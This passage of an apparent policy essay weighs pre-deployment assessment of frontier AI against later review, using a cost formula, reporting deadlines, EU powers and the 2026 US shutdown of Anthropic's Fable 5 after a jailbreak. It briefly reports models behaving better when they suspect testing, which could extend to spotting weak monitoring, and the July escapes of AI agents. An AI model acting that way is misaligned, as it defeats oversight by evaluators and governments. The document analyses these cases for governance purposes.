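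Article 17 requires the state of origin to notify the affected state of an emergency "without delay" and by the fastest means available. The Commission takes "without delay" to mean immediately upon learning of the emergency. Article 16 requires contingency plans, prepared where appropriate with the states at risk. For an AI model, such a plan could name the officials to call in each country and the person at the developer who can switch the model off.

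None of these duties replaces prior assessment. The Commission prefers prevention because compensation often cannot restore what the victims have lost. Affected states also have a practical reason to be wary of relying on later review. Although Uruguay had skipped procedural steps, the Court refused to order the removal of a working mill on that ground alone.

### When later review can replace prior assessment

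Review after deployment is an adequate substitute when the harm is detectable, reversible, and slow to grow compared with the response, and when someone can withdraw the model. The overly flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 nearly met all these conditions. The problem was obvious to users, and OpenAI reacted within days.

A government can treat the choice as a comparison of costs. Releasing first is better if

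cost of waiting > p × (h × t + K)

Here p is the chance that the model has a serious hazard that prior assessment would have caught, and h is the harm per day while the hazard lasts. The response time, t, is the number of days it takes to detect the harm, decide what to do and withdraw the model. K is the permanent harm, which withdrawal cannot undo.

Suppose that a 30-day wait costs $10 million a day in lost benefits, or $300 million in all. The model runs on the developer's servers and has a 2 percent chance of a hazard that would do $200 million of harm a day until the model is withdrawn, plus $1 billion of permanent harm. Detection takes 14 days, the decision three and withdrawal one, for a total of 18 days. The expected harm from releasing first is 0.02 × ($200 million × 18 + $1 billion) = $92 million. This is well below the $300 million lost by waiting, so releasing first is better.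 These figures are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what the answer depends on.

| Case | Days until the harm stops | Permanent harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, quick decision | 18 | $1 billion | $92 million |
| Hosted model, slow decision | 75 | $1 billion | $320 million |
| Hosted model, disaster | 18 | $50 billion | $1.07 billion |
| Downloadable weights | 365 | $1 billion | $1.48 billion |

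In the slow case, the harm happens abroad and the affected state needs 60 days to persuade the state of origin to act. Cross-border cases are prone to this delay because the government that can order a withdrawal is not the one whose citizens are being harmed. The same hosted model could therefore fail the test when the harm is abroad, even if it passes when the harm is domestic.

In the disaster case, most of the harm is permanent, as it would be if someone started an epidemic with the model's help, so a faster response would hardly reduce it. Even if the government could withdraw the model instantly, the expected harm would be $1 billion.

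With downloadable weights, the developer can delete its own copy within a day but not anyone else's. The table assumes that defenders need a year to fix the weaknesses that the model exploits. Releasing first would be better only if they could fix them within 70 days. The expected total would still be about $500 million if only four months of harm were counted, on the argument that a rival would have published a comparable model anyway. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about that long. Detection would probably also be slower, because the developer cannot see what people do with their own copies.

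Nobody knows p or K precisely for a frontier model. If the chance of a hazard in the disaster case were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, the expected harm would fall to $107 million and releasing first would look better. The formula can't settle a case like that, but a government using it has to state which guess it is relying on. The total also doesn't show who bears the losses. Delay mainly hurts the developer and its customers, while the harm may fall on countries that get little benefit from the model.

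### What use reveals and tests miss

Supporters of later review can point out that tests before release miss problems that appear in use, as they did with Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Researchers at Amazon still found a way around some of them within two days of the release, although its seriousness is disputed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that developers themselves describe many of their evaluations as harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, with results that depend on the tools around the model.

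If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, a longer test may only record more good behaviour. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-6 Astra have already raised this concern. Real use gives a model fewer signs of a test, but a model that can recognize a test might also learn to recognize when monitoring is weak.

The objection to relying on review after deployment is that some harms cannot be undone. Discovering through an epidemic that a model's biology safeguards were inadequate would not help the people who had already died. Tests before deployment are imperfect, which is a reason to add later review, but the hazards they do catch are still worth catching.

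Staged release is a sensible compromise for less extreme harms. RUSI notes that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 to give people time to assess each version. With a small group of users, reviewers can learn from real use while the daily harm stays low. If a limited release cut the daily harm in the slow case from $200 million to $20 million, the expected harm would fall from $320 million to $50 million. A limited release would do much less to prevent a disaster that needs only one malicious user.

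### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Later review depends on hearing about problems quickly. Three sets of rules now set deadlines for frontier developers.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| The EU's Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

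In the example above, the 12 extra days between 72 hours and 15 days would let a real hazard do another $2.4 billion of damage. The penalties are small by comparison, since New York's fines reach only $1 million for a first violation.

These deadlines start once the developer knows about the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can take months to find a problem and still report it on time. A report also does not oblige anyone to act. Neither American law gives foreign governments a right to see the reports, so an affected state might learn of a danger from the news. A duty like article 17's, under which the state of origin immediately passes on any report of danger abroad, would solve this problem with little effort.

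### The European Commission's powers

The EU has the clearest legal basis for later review. RUSI contrasts the American framework, which relies on a classified threshold, with articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, which state publicly when the Commission may demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market or have the model withdrawn, and can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

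The Commission's first uses of these powers concern the July escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents. By mid-October, Euronews reported, the Commission had asked both developers how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, about five months after the escapes, although it lacked enforcement powers for the first few weeks of that period. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers these tests entirely.

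An investigation can take five months without much harm if the developer has already fixed the problem, but that would be far too slow under the conditions above if the problem were still going on. The Commission's powers also stop at the EU's borders. It could remove a dangerous model from the European market, but someone elsewhere could still use that model to attack a European hospital.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

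The United States acted much faster in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. It had told the government about the planned release several times without objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the same day.

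| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to an administration official |
| 1 p.m. | A call gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 5:21 p.m. | The export-control letter arrives |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The official described hours of talks, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came with no earlier sign that the government saw a security threat. The law firm HSF Kramer treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order, but the source said the deadline came hours before the letter and the company let it pass.

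The letter's licence requirement for foreign persons applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. HSF Kramer describes the requirement as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

### The disputed reasons

The administration said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

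Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down. But Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding instead of fixing it or pausing access.

In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions two other explanations: that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to a powerful model without White House permission, and that it was quarreling with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may well have been the trigger, but that report makes it harder to believe it was the only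 reason.

### Users abroad

British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government, alleging "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, so the court never decided whether the shutdown order was lawful.

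The French AI and Digital Council complains in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that the suspension was unilateral and came without notice. Politicians in France, Finland and Germany argued that Europe needed AI that a foreign government could not switch off. Froman expects some countries to choose weaker models for the same reason. Withdrawing a model can therefore also do harm across borders, especially where hospitals or security teams depend on it.

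The order was also a strange way to protect other countries, because it treated foreign users as the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using both models, and an attack from the United States on a foreign bank would have been as easy as before. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A similar order in future might therefore cut off only foreigners.

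### How access returned

Anthropic had senior technical staff in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June.

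In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It says the US testing body CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which makes the original emergency look less urgent.

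### Fast withdrawal without criteria

Anthropic switched the models off less than five hours after the letter arrived, so withdrawing a hosted model need not add a day to the response time. Deciding whether to withdraw the models was harder. The government acted about a day after Jassy's call, apparently without independently checking Amazon's claim, and sorting out the consequences took more than two weeks.

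The comparison should also include the cost of false alarms. At $10 million a day, as in the earlier example, an unjustified 18-day suspension would cost $180 million, more than half the cost of a planned 30-day wait.

Clear criteria would reduce this risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes the government for acting with no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

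- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

This would be a clear improvement, but companies are defining the scale, and affected states would want a say in setting the score at which a government must act.

Rasser proposes an emergency review that would give officials 72 hours to check a specific claim. They could then issue a temporary order, and would have to publish or file a written finding within 30 days. The order would lapse if they missed a deadline. The remedy would depend on severity, so a narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring. If the review is used across borders, the state of origin should also alert other governments when the 72 hours begin, so they can prepare both for an attack and for losing the model.

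### Late trials of medicines

Later review can also fail because nobody finishes it. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can sell such a drug based on an early sign, such as shrinking tumours, if it promises to run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of them, at least one trial had missed its original completion date. Four were more than five years late, including one that was nearly twelve years late. Between 2018 and 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

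A finished trial does not always lead to quick action either. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial published in 2019 found no benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, but the company resisted and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish testing it quickly, and patients who can already get it may not want to join a trial that might give them a placebo. An AI developer would also have less reason to finish a review quickly after release, since its revenue would be coming in and its best staff would have moved on to the next model. The comparison also makes reviewing AI after release look safer than it is, because a drug with accelerated approval has already gone through safety trials and a regulator's review.

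In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Congress also required progress reports about every six months and made approvals faster to withdraw. Governments could copy this for hosted models by having reviewers in place, with access and a list of questions, on the day of release. Permission to offer the model would end on a fixed date unless the reviewers had reported.

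An expiry date would have to be early, because developers often replace a model within six months. It would achieve very little for models whose weights have been published.
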